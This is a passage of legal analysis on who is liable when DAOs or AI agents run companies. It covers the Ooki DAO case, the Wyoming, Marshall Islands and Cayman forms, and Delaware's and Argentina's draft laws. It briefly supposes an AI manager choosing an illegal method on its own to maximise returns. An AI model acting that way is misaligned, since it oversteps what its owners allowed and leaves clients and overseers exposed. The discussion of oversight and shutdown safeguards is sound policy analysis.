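The leading American case concerns a trading program called the bZx Protocol. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran it from June 2019 through their company bZeroX. Users put up collateral and bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, considered this an illegal exchange because bZeroX had not registered and did not check its customers' identities. The company held "administrator keys", which let it change the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds.

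In August 2021 bZeroX transferred control to a DAO, which later renamed itself Ooki DAO. Kistner said publicly that when regulators demanded compliance there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". *CFTC Takes Aim at DAO Members in bZeroX Settlement* (2022), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the remark from the regulator's order. According to the CFTC (2022), bZeroX and its founders settled for a $250,000 penalty in September 2022. The agency sued Ooki DAO in a California federal court the same day.

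A lawsuit can proceed only if the defendant receives the court papers, a step known as service. Ooki DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on its website and posted them on its discussion forum. Two advocacy groups and two investment firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, told the court that this was not adequate service.

Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected their arguments in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that a group that deals with the public only through a chat box and a forum can receive legal papers there too. Its members had discussed the case on the forum and held a snapshot vote on how to respond, so they knew about it. As a precaution, he also ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

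The objectors also argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick replied that the CFTC was suing an organisation made up of the token holders, who now controlled the keys, and was not suing the holders individually. Under California law, a group is an unincorporated association if its members share a purpose and act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognise the group. The token holders had consented to join, since anyone who did not want the votes could sell the tokens, and their common purpose was to govern the DAO. Holders who voted against a proposal or never voted still belonged to the association. Orrick found that fairness required recognising it because the platform was operating unregistered and "someone must be responsible".

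Ooki DAO never appeared in court, and Orrick entered a default judgment against it in June 2023. His *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) found that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, which expressly includes associations. He imposed the statutory penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in all. The court's *Judgment* (2023) also permanently bans the DAO from trading and orders it to take down its website. American web hosts and domain registrars that receive notice of the judgment must also remove the site. Orrick thought this might be the only way to give the ban any effect. Orders to such companies can make a smart contract harder to use, although a court cannot rewrite the contract itself.

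The decision has limits as a precedent, though the CFTC called it precedent-setting. Only outside groups defended the DAO, and because the judgment was by default, the court assumed that the CFTC's factual allegations were true. Orrick's ruling also does not bind other courts.

### Who had to pay

The judgment was against the DAO, so the obvious source of payment was its treasury. Orrick observed that it was unclear whether the regulator could make individual token holders pay. Bean and Kistner were more exposed because the regulator found in their settlement that, as members of the DAO, they were liable for the debts from its violations (CFTC, 2023).

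One CFTC commissioner published a dissent, objecting that the majority had relied on two contract disputes and a tort case, all between private parties under state law. In those cases, members had to pay an association's debts, whereas a civil penalty is a punishment that only the government can impose. The objection would be strong for a token holder who had only voted on the DAO's new name, but it is weaker for two founders who built the platform and gave it to a DAO hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach.

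### Token holders as partners

Private plaintiffs have instead argued that DAOs are general partnerships. In California, people who carry on a business together for profit can be partners even if they never intended to form a partnership. Each partner is jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one of them.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, nineteen people sued for negligence over losses on the same protocol. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Denying in Part and Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss* lists Bean, Kistner and two investment companies among the defendants. In March 2023 the judge let the main claim continue. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* reports that the court found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and its token holders were partners. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as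 General Partners* notes that the judge was especially critical of Kistner's remark about regulators. The law firm also advises caution, because a judge must accept the plaintiffs' version of the facts at that stage.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* extended the idea to investors. Lido pools customers' ether, a cryptocurrency, and earns rewards by using it to help run the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on a public exchange and sold them at a loss. Goldman explains in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that the DAO had raised its first money mainly from three firms. Two of them, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, had told Orrick that a DAO could not be sued as an association.

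On 18 November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the claims against some of the investors. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that he relied mainly on the allegation that they had taken a meaningful part in running Lido. He did not decide how far the partnership extends, so the ruling does not tell buyers whether holding a token would make them partners. CryptoSlate's *US court rules DAOs can face legal liability under partnership law* quotes him as writing that the partnership might include only the founders, or everyone who has voted on a proposal or holds a token.

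These two rulings allowed the claims to go ahead without ordering anyone to pay, but they already matter to someone in Maja's position. Her storm fund makes no profit, so a court would be more likely to treat it as an association than as a partnership. If the members began lending the money at interest and sharing the proceeds, a borrower they had defrauded might be able to collect everything from Maja alone, because she owns a hotel and the other members are harder to find.

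### When the voters are programs

Dolphin CL, a company that appeared in the Lido case on the DAO's side, argued that Lido is "just autonomous software that runs without human management", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). The owner of an AI agent could make the same argument. It did not get the Lido case dismissed, but it deserves more attention where software actually makes the decisions.

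If Maja let an AI agent vote with her tokens, she would still be the token holder. Under Orrick's reasoning, token holders belong to the association even if they never vote, so leaving the voting to software would not take her out of it.

If programs controlled all the tokens, the position would be less clear. An association needs at least two persons, and the objectors in the Ooki case never disputed that the token holders were persons. A court would have to identify who had put in the money, set up the agents or could take the money back. If it found two or more people running a business together, they could be partners. If it found only Henrik Dahl, there would be no partnership. He would be trading alone through software and would owe the debts himself.

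A case is harder when nobody can change the program or retrieve the money any longer. Orrick's answer to the technology argument depended on people holding keys, and he limited it to the facts before him. Without key holders, a plaintiff could still sue the people who built or launched the program, if they had done something wrong and were still alive.

An AI agent that operates without a company therefore gives its users little protection. Liability falls on whoever took part, and judges have so far defined taking part broadly. Forming a company is the usual way to avoid this, and Matsumura and Hopkins recommend in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that DAOs consider such a "legal wrapper", along with insurance. Several governments now offer legal wrappers for DAOs. Argentina's bill on automated companies also has articles on DAOs, which are covered in the section on that bill.

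### Wyoming's DAO company

Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO register as a special kind of LLC. Founders could choose a "member managed" company or, if its smart contracts could be updated, an "algorithmically managed" one. For a short time, an American statute expressly provided for companies managed by software.

Wyoming dropped the category a year later in the Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022). Founders must now state how the members will manage the company and how much of the management an algorithm will do. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* describes this as a difference of degree instead of a choice between two types. The current rule, in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109*, gives management to the members, or to the members together with any smart contracts, so software can share in management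 but cannot be the sole manager. Every smart contract must also be open to modification, so a founder cannot lock in a program forever.

Another section, *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114*, dissolves a DAO that is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". A DAO must also dissolve if all its members withdraw, or if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* has a box for the loss of human control, but it is unclear who would file the form for a DAO that no person controls. A creditor or another interested party would more likely ask a court to dissolve the company.

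Both of Bayern's methods would fail under these rules. Helm would have to dissolve once Dahl left it without members, and two companies that owned each other would have no human in control. But the rules cover only companies that register as DAOs. Wyoming's ordinary LLC law follows the model statute Bayern based his argument on, so a founder who wanted no human involvement could form an ordinary LLC instead.

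Wyoming requires little information about the people involved in a DAO company. The company needs a registered agent in the state and must supply a public identifier for its smart contract within 30 days of filing. Its members owe no fiduciary duty to the company or to each other unless the founding documents say so, according to Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-110*. They owe only good faith and fair dealing, a much lower standard than a trustee's. If Maja held most of the tokens in a family DAO, she could usually vote for what suited her, even if it left Emil worse off.

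### Wyoming's nonprofit association

Some DAOs do not want to register. Byrne (2024) explains in *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section* that an unincorporated association can form simply by its members' agreement, but that English unincorporated associations do not give their members limited liability. In 2024, Wyoming created a version for DAOs that protects its members. The association can own property and appear in court in its own name, and its debts are separate from its members'.

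A group needs at least 100 members to use this form. A working draft from the Wyoming Legislature (2023) provided for administrators who carry out tasks at the members' direction. The association's governing principles can include algorithms and smart contracts, so a program could apply the members' rules to each payment. Replacing the members with one program would be much harder. A founder might try to reach 100 members by using shell companies that follow the same AI model, but each would have to join by consent, and no court has considered whether those companies would count toward the minimum.

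The ban on dividends also rules this form out for most private fortunes. Justia's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2025) lists a section that prohibits distributing profits but permits compensation and some other payments. The form would suit Maja's storm fund reasonably well, but Dahl could not use it to support his children.

### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* lets a DAO register as an LLC and call itself "algorithmically managed", an option Wyoming has abandoned. The smart contract then manages the company unless the founding documents provide otherwise. Members owe no fiduciary duties by default, and each company must display a prominent notice that its rules may reduce or remove such duties.

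Under the act, however, the registrar can order a DAO to dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". When it forms, and every year afterwards, the DAO must report its beneficial owners' names, birth dates, addresses, passport numbers and related blockchain wallets. The report covers anyone with at least 25 per cent of the membership or votes or, if nobody has that much, whoever is actually in control. Lying in it is unlawful. The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Beneficial Ownership Regulations, 2023* define a beneficial owner as a natural person, so naming an AI agent would not satisfy the registrar.

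These two parts of the law fit together only if "control" means something less than management. One person might hold most of the tokens, or have the power to dissolve the company, while the contract makes every ordinary decision. The act does not specify how much power counts as control. Unlike Wyoming's law, it does not require that anyone be able to change the smart contract. Dahl could name a cousin who holds a quarter of the tokens and never looks at the company, and the registrar would receive a complete report with a valid passport number. The cousin would in effect be a nominee, a problem Cayman courts had already faced in Weavering.

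The main practical check is probably the registered agent. The consolidated act gives that job to a single private firm, MIDAO Directory Services, although the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (Amendment) Act, 2023* (2023) had left the choice to regulations. Because it sees every application, the firm could notice the same person named on fifty of them. It could also be overwhelmed if thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands, a scenario that the section on multiplying companies examines.

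### Foundations and the Cayman foundation company

DAOs also use foundations, like the one Dahl considered for his children. A foundation has no owners to vote out bad council or board members, so the founder often appoints a person, who may be called a supervisor, guardian or protector, to oversee the council or board.

Under the foundation provisions in the Wyoming Legislature's *Title 17*, a foundation lasts forever unless its founding articles say otherwise, and nobody can change its purpose unless the articles allow it or a court orders it. If the purpose is charitable, the founder, the board or the protector can sue to enforce it. The articles may name the "individuals" who will be the first directors and protector, which suggests that the legislators had humans in mind.

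The Cayman Islands introduced the foundation company in 2017. It has directors but cannot pay dividends to its members. It can have no members if its constitution permits this and it has at least one supervisor. Its secretary must be a person or firm authorized to provide company management services in Cayman. DAOs use foundation companies to sign contracts, hold software rights and pay developers, and the constitution can instruct the directors to carry out token votes. People who deal with the DAO then have a company to sue, which makes a court less likely to treat the token holders as partners, though one still could if they run a separate business together.

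| Arrangement | Human beings required | Who must be named | Who pays the debts | Can software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAO without an entity | Courts look for the people behind it | Nobody | The common fund, and perhaps any token holder | In practice, until someone sues |
| Wyoming DAO company | One in control | Registered agent | The company | No, members must share management |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | At least 100 members direct it | Nobody, in order to exist | The association | No, but it can apply the members' rules |
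| Marshall Islands DAO company | One in control | Registered agent and beneficial owners | The company | Yes, for ordinary management |
| Cayman foundation company | None on the board | Directors and a local secretary | The company | Only through a corporate director |

### Could an AI run the council?

A model cannot be a director of any Cayman company, including a foundation company, but Dahl could appoint Helm as a corporate director and let the model make Helm's decisions. He could also have the constitution require the directors to follow the model, as other foundations follow token votes. The directors would still owe duties to the foundation company, which under the Weavering decisions include supervising whoever does the work. A director who never checked the model would therefore be in breach, even if an exclusion clause meant he paid no damages.

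The supervisor matters here much as the enforcer does in a STAR trust. A foundation company may have no shareholders to complain about losses, and under Cayman's default rule its beneficiaries have no rights against it. If Dahl made a second software-run company the supervisor, Maja and Emil might have no way to stop the fund from being lost. The licensed secretary would notice missing filings but is not responsible for judging investments.

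The model would be easier to supervise if the founder wrote a narrow purpose. A supervisor can tell whether a payment helped to maintain the house in Lisbon, but would find it much harder to tell whether one served "the welfare of the Dahl family", which a model could use to justify almost any payment. Dahl could reduce the risk by appointing Anna Reis as supervisor, with a right to read the model's records and the power to replace Helm. The constitution could also make her answerable for using those powers carefully. She would have to understand the model well enough to know when to stop it, but would not need to approve each payment.

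## Delaware's draft law on companies managed by AI

Software can run a Cayman foundation company only if something else, such as Helm, holds the board seat. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would remove this intermediary by creating the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager. It would let approved applicants try out the AIC under state supervision.

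Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sat on the subcommittee that worked on it, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that legislators would not consider it until 2027. The bill needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. It would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

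### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC would be a legal person with exactly one owner, called the member, who designates an AI agent as manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". It counts an AI agent as a "person" only where that word refers to the manager, so the agent could hold that office but could not own anything.

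The member may be a human or a Delaware company, partnership or statutory trust. But during the trial, only entities formed in Delaware can apply, and the applicant must become the member. Henrik Dahl would therefore first need to set up a Delaware company, say Quay LLC, to form Helm AIC. The option of a human member would matter if the legislature later made the AIC permanent. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the trial, hopes the legislature will do this.

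Neither of Bayern's designs would work as an AIC. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, whatever its operating agreement says, and one AIC cannot own another. The draft is less strict about who is behind the member. The registered agent must have contact details for an individual who acts on Quay's behalf, but that individual need not own Quay or be liable for its debts.

Quay would also keep the power to retrain or replace the agent, change the company's purpose by filing an amendment, or dissolve the company. If Helm had no manager, Quay would have to run it and appoint a new agent within 30 days. By Penner's test, the agent looks more like Dahl's broker than like a trustee, since Quay could dismiss it at will.

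### A supervised trial

The draft calls the trial a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which officials lift some rules for a few supervised businesses. Quay would have to describe what it wants to test, the risks to other people, and how it would wind the test down. It would also have to list the Delaware laws it wants lifted, and an agency that administers one of them could refuse. Finally, it would have to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent when the test ends, or earlier if officials suspend it.

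That oath is the draft's safeguard for shutting down an agent. The committee that admits applicants must find their plans for monitoring and ending the test sufficient, but the draft does not require applicants to demonstrate them. Switching off an agent also does not recover money it has already sent.

The committee has ten voting members, including the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, or their designees. Applicants cannot appeal its decisions. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because the draft sends all disputes over an AIC's approved transactions to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and the Supreme Court hears appeals from that court.

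Each test may last up to 24 months, and the sandbox as a whole 30. Before dealing with anyone, Helm would have to disclose:

- who its member is, and its registration number
- that the law shields the member from liability
- that the state does not endorse the test, and when it will end
- where to complain, and that any dispute must go to the Court of Chancery

The Secretary of State could suspend the test immediately and order the company dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the law or activity beyond what the committee approved.

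Under the draft, an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. Quinn's article begins with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets prices and hires staff. The shop could not operate as an AIC because it sells to individual shoppers.

### When the owner has to pay

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part, and compared it to that of any limited liability company. Section 81-303 of the draft also makes the company's debts its own, but gives owners more protection. The owner of an ordinary company can be held liable if the claimant shows that the company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. The member of an AIC could not be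 held liable on those grounds alone if the company was "adequately capitalized" when it caused the harm.

Under section 81-102, an AIC is adequately capitalized if it meets five conditions:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for its businesses.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, meaning debts that depend on a future event such as the outcome of a lawsuit.
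5. It holds at least the minimum capital amount in cash or in securities that it can quickly turn into cash.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft includes no figure. Suppose it is $500,000, and Helm AIC manages foreign currency for shipping companies. Helm has $600,000 in cash, $200,000 in other assets and $100,000 of debts. The agent misreads a price feed and sells a client's currency for $20 million less than it is worth. The client sues Helm and wins.

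| | Just before the sale | After the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Total liabilities | $100,000 | $20,100,000 |
| Minimum capital amount | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Assets needed to pass condition 4 | More than $600,000 | More than $20,600,000 |
| Result | Pass | Short by $19,800,000 |

Helm can pay about four cents of each dollar it owes. Quay loses the money it put in, but because Helm passed the test at the time of the sale, the client cannot recover the rest by arguing that Helm was only Quay's instrument.

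The client's lawyers would probably challenge the second condition, arguing that $800,000 was never sufficient capital for a business that moves tens of millions. Quay would reply that the money easily covered Helm's running costs. The draft does not settle whether sufficiency depends on what a company spends or on the damage it could do, and these amounts differ greatly when software can trade faster than anyone can check.

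The timing of the losses also matters. If the $20 million came from forty sales that lost $500,000 each, the first loss would create a contingent liability large enough to fail the test, so the rule would protect Quay for the first sale but not for the other thirty-nine. The client would still have to prove that Helm was Quay's instrument or agent, because failing the test removes a defence but does not itself make the member liable. The sponsors' summary in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, makes losing the shield sound more automatic than it is.

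However much capital the company has, the member is liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member is also liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The willfulness test is easier for claimants to meet than the test in Weavering, because a violation is willful if the person committing it "should have known" that the law prohibited the conduct. But the member must have *used* the company to commit the violation. If Quay told the agent to maximise returns and the agent chose an illegal method itself, a court would have to decide whether Quay had used the company to break the law.

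Another part of the draft may undo the shield. Section 81-402 requires the member to keep adding capital so that the company stays adequately capitalized, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, these sections could let the client make Quay pay in the missing $19.8 million and then collect it from Helm. Yet section 81-303 protects the member from having to pay the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. A judge might limit the duty to ordinary running losses, since the drafter meant to protect owners, but the text contains no such limit. Legislators should settle the point before they vote, because in this example it determines whether Quay owes $19.8 million.

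If the client won that argument, Quay might have no money to pay it. Quay must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the continuing duty is to fund Helm, not Quay. The draft also does not require insurance, which Cayman requires of the corporate directors of funds. A shipping company could at least read Helm's disclosure and ask Dahl for a personal guarantee beforehand, but a stranger whose computer system the agent damaged could not.

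### What a court would presume the agent knew

Section 81-103 of the draft would make it much harder for an AIC to use Stefan Peterson's defence in Weavering, that he had overlooked part of a report. A court would presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. If Helm AIC had been the Weavering fund's director and its agent had processed PNC's seven-page report, a liquidator would not have to prove that the agent noticed the counterparty's name on the last page. Helm would have to show that it did not know the name, though the draft leaves open whether a court could let it rebut the presumption.

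The words "can derive" are broad. Given a fund's accounts and a few public records, a strong model could work out that a supplier was insolvent or that two customers had the same owner. Helm would presumably be taken to know these things even if the agent never looked into them. A company with a more capable model would be taken to know more, which gives its owner some reason to use a less capable one. A court might limit the rule to facts that the agent had some reason to derive.

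The presumptions also cover only the agent and the AIC, not the member, who has the money. The client could use them to show that Helm acted deliberately, but Helm would still have only $800,000. The presumptions might even make it harder to collect from an insurer, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended.

The same section would also deem everyone except the member to know what is in the company's public filings, including its stated purpose. This affects which contracts bind the company. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a commentary by a practising lawyer, claims that a contract would bind an AIC only if its compliance system could prove that the agent had authority. The draft has no such condition. It makes the manager a legal agent of the company and requires a signed record of each action, and ordinary agency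 law would determine whether a contract was binding. The commentary is more convincing when it adds that a contract would probably bind the company if the counterparty had no way of knowing about an internal limit, such as a cap on trades written only in Helm's operating agreement. If Helm's certificate gave its purpose as currency management and the agent ordered a ship, the seller would have a weaker claim because it would be deemed to know that purpose.

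### Who owes the fiduciary duties

Section 81-405 states only that the member owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. No matching section covers the manager. The agent must follow the act and the operating agreement, which binds it without a signature. It could obey both and still favour Dahl's friends in each close decision.

A court might fill the gap by holding that the manager owes the company loyalty. The draft makes the manager an agent of the company, and agents ordinarily owe loyalty under general principles of law and equity, which the draft leaves in force where they do not conflict with it. But the AI could not pay damages, so in practice the only sanctions would be for Quay to replace it or for the state to end the test.

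Quay's duties are also hard to enforce, because only the member may sue in the AIC's name. If Quay neglected Helm, Quay would have to sue itself. A receiver appointed by the Court of Chancery to wind up the company could perhaps bring the claim. Until then, creditors could demand only that Quay contribute capital. The Delaware drafters gave the AI more power than Li proposed and left the duties with its owner.

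### Could Helm AIC be a trustee or a director?

The draft bars an AIC from using "trust" or "bank" in its name, but this rule doesn't limit what the AIC can do. Its ban on banking refers to a section of Delaware's corporation law about taking deposits and issuing notes that circulate as money, and a trustee that holds shares and a house does neither. Helm could state that its purpose is to act as trustee of the Dahl family trust, and as a legal person it could take title to the house in Lisbon.

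The trial would still suit a family trust badly. Helm could deal only with entities. The draft counts a trust as an entity, but Maja, Emil and Kirsten are individuals, so the committee would have to accept that paying them was not part of the test. Helm might also need a trust company's licence, or an exemption that the banking regulator could block. The trust should last until Dahl's son turns thirty, but Helm's test would end within 24 months. A participant with continuing obligations must keep meeting them or find someone else to do so, which for the Dahls would probably mean Anna Reis. The trial would better suit a commercial trust, such as one that holds security for a group of banks until a borrower repays them.

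The capital test would need adjusting for any trustee, because the draft does not specify whether property that an AIC holds on trust counts towards its total assets. If it counted, a €40 million family fund would let Helm pass the fourth condition with almost no money of its own to compensate the family. A court ought to exclude trust property, because a trustee's own creditors generally cannot reach it.

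Becoming a director would be easier. The BVI accepts a company as sole director, so Helm AIC could run Dahl Holdings with no human on either board. As an entity, Dahl Holdings would count as a counterparty. The remaining doubt is whether the sandbox covers foreign directorships, since it exists to give access to the Delaware market. The committee can make agreements with foreign regulators about operating abroad, but the draft does not indicate whether a foreign directorship would require one.

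A BVI registered agent would have better reasons to accept Helm AIC than the original Helm Ltd, since the new company would have a named member, minimum capital and records of every action. Those who deal with Dahl Holdings would gain much less, because Helm would owe its disclosures to Dahl Holdings, its counterparty. A bank lending to Dahl Holdings might never learn that software ran Dahl Holdings.

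The shield might also protect Quay less well abroad. If Dahl or Quay kept instructing the agent, a BVI court could treat them as shadow directors. Any resulting liability would be for their own conduct, which the draft leaves to other law. The Innovation Attorney reports that scholars have begun to ask whether a court in another American state would respect the shield if a resident of that state sued. That resident might be a bystander who, unlike a counterparty, has not agreed to sue in Delaware.

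### The case for the bill

Patibanda-Sanchez made the case in *Fortune* in July 2026 with John Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, sells AI compliance software and leads the state's partnership with industry on the project. Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company with no human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay expect autonomous commerce to happen whatever legislators do, and want each system to have a legal identity so that a court can find it and order it to pay. They warn that without an accountable home in the United States, the activity will "migrate offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure".

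The argument about identity is strong if Bayern is right about existing law. A founder who can already form a memberless LLC does not have to put up capital, keep a log or warn anyone, so a creditor would find an AIC much easier to deal with. The offshore argument is weaker, because anyone who wanted to avoid supervision could still use a Cayman LLC, and the people who volunteer for a state pilot program are likely to be those whom a court could already find. The bill would do more against offshore vehicles if banks and suppliers came to expect AIC status before dealing with software.

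Patrick Callahan, who chaired the subcommittee, said Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its trading platforms. He argued that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents make mistakes. This accountability gap is much wider for a small company with no visible owner than for Morgan Stanley, a regulated bank with plenty of money and a known address.

Delaware also has money at stake. Taxes and fees from more than two million companies bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit". At the draft's annual tax of $1,000, 20,000 AICs would add only one per cent to that income, so the trial would earn little. The larger gain would come from a permanent form that founders everywhere wanted, perhaps in great numbers, since a business can split itself into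 many such companies.

### The case against it

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked excessively generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The usual argument for limited liability, that investors would not fund a business if they could lose everything through the mistakes of managers they cannot watch, fits an AIC poorly. Quay, the only owner, chooses the agent, can retrain it and has access to all its records, so it is better placed than anyone else to prevent the harm. Supporters can answer that the shield would be temporary and come with capital requirements, but that answer depends heavily on the minimum capital, which the Secretary of State has yet to set.

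An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether one could run a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", then added that he did not think a company would do that. The act itself would not rule it out, but the committee could refuse the application.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) objects that Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run the programme, promoted it jointly with the founder of Norm Ai, which is helping to design it. This is a conflict of interest even if both are sincere, because every AIC would need records of what its agent did, and Norm Ai's software, as the Innovation Attorney describes it, checks an agent's actions against its authority and generates such records. Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee, appoint two of its members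 and set the minimum capital.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. TechSpot reports that he warned of federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, the committee accused the project of a "lack of transparency".

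### What the public could see

The draft exempts from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act everything that applicants and participants submit, and requires committee members to keep those records confidential. State and federal agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries could still obtain them. These provisions are hard to reconcile with what Meyer and Callahan promised. Meyer promised "transparency, public trust, and thoughtful oversight" when he announced the sandbox programme, according to Delaware News, the state's press service. Callahan told a meeting that regulators and the public would be "involved from the start", Government Technology reported.

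Anyone could look up Helm's certificate of formation and find its purpose and the name of its member. This is an improvement on ordinary Delaware LLCs, which do not have to name their members in that document. But if the member is Quay LLC, the reader learns nothing about Dahl. The application, with its list of risks, would be secret, and so would reports of failures and complaints from earlier clients. A shipping company deciding whether to trust Helm with its currency would have to rely on Helm's own disclosure.

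Some secrecy is reasonable, since companies would not hand over details of their models if competitors could request them. An exemption for trade secrets would protect those details without keeping accidents secret. Under the draft's exemption, a client that sues Helm could still seek Helm's records through the court, and those records might show that the agent had recognised the mistake before it completed the sale.

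The public would learn about the trial mainly from the committee's reports. Interim reports are optional, and the final report, though compulsory, is not due until six months after the last test ends. If the trial started on the latest date the draft allows, six months after the bill became law, the sandbox would close on the day the whole act expired. The duty to publish the findings could then lapse before the report was due, just as legislators were deciding whether to make the AIC permanent.

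## Argentina's bill on automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's companies law, which dates from the 1970s. The bill provides for two kinds of business that run on software, the automated company and the DAO. Its rules would be permanent and open to anyone, whereas Delaware's draft would let approved applicants test one new kind of company for up to two years.

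President Javier Milei has promoted the bill as a way to allow "non-human corporations". The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (General Companies Law) is less radical than that name suggests. Only nine of its 277 articles deal specifically with automated companies, and the ordinary rules on owners and managers cover most of what those articles leave out.

### A company without employees

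Under Article 14, a company of any type is an automated company if it pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Its founding document must declare this, and its name must include the word "Automatizada". The company must pay out of its own assets for harm that its software causes.

The article does not change who owns or manages the company. Suppose Henrik Dahl forms Helm Automatizada to manage investments. Helm needs at least one member, because article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who commit to contributing to it, so Bayern's memberless company would not qualify. The member can be another company, so Dahl's name need not appear. But if he asked a cousin to hold Helm's shares for him, articles 20 and 21 would prohibit the arrangement and make both liable without limit for debts Helm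 could not pay.

Helm also needs a manager. Article 88 reserves management for human beings and legal persons, so an AI model cannot be the manager. If Dahl appoints a second company as manager, article 92 requires that company to designate one human being to do the job permanently, and makes the company and its representative jointly liable for that person's conduct. In the BVI, by contrast, a chain of corporate directors need not end with a human being.

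Managers must act loyally and carefully and put the company's interest above any other, regardless of who appointed them. Hiring an outside firm to run the business does not reduce these duties, so leaving everything to a model probably would not either. If Dahl regularly ran Helm without being formally appointed as its manager, he would owe the same duties.

A founder who wanted no human manager might be able to rely on the rules for the simplified joint-stock company, or SAS. Its members decide how to organise it, and the bill's general chapter, which contains articles 88 and 92, applies only if they have not agreed otherwise. Under article 2, a rule is optional in case of doubt. The text does not settle whether the members may therefore give the management to a model. The founder could argue that they may, but a judge could reply that article 88 determines who is capable of holding the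 office and that private agreement cannot change this.

### A DAO with a human signature

The bill is more permissive with DAOs. Article 258 lets a DAO be wholly or partly autonomous and run according to its protocol, the technical and governance rules that determine how it works. The rules on managers apply only where they are compatible with this, so a DAO could probably operate without a manager.

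If Maja Dahl's 300 hotel owners registered their storm fund as an Argentine DAO, they would risk only what they had paid in. That would spare them the American argument that token holders are partners (see the section on DAOs in court and in statute). A claimant would also know where to send a complaint, because notices sent to a company's registered electronic address bind it even if it has no office.

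The bill still involves humans at several points. The DAO must have at least one human legal representative, who binds it "in all acts that require human intervention". The bill does not list these acts, but they would presumably include signing an office lease.

It must also have a promoter, the person who signs the founding document and takes charge of the registration. The promoter has unlimited liability, but only for debts incurred to form and register the DAO. If Maja were the promoter and hired a lawyer for the registration, she would owe the fee personally until the DAO was registered and took over the debt. If the protocol lost the whole fund a year later, her liability as promoter would not cover the loss.

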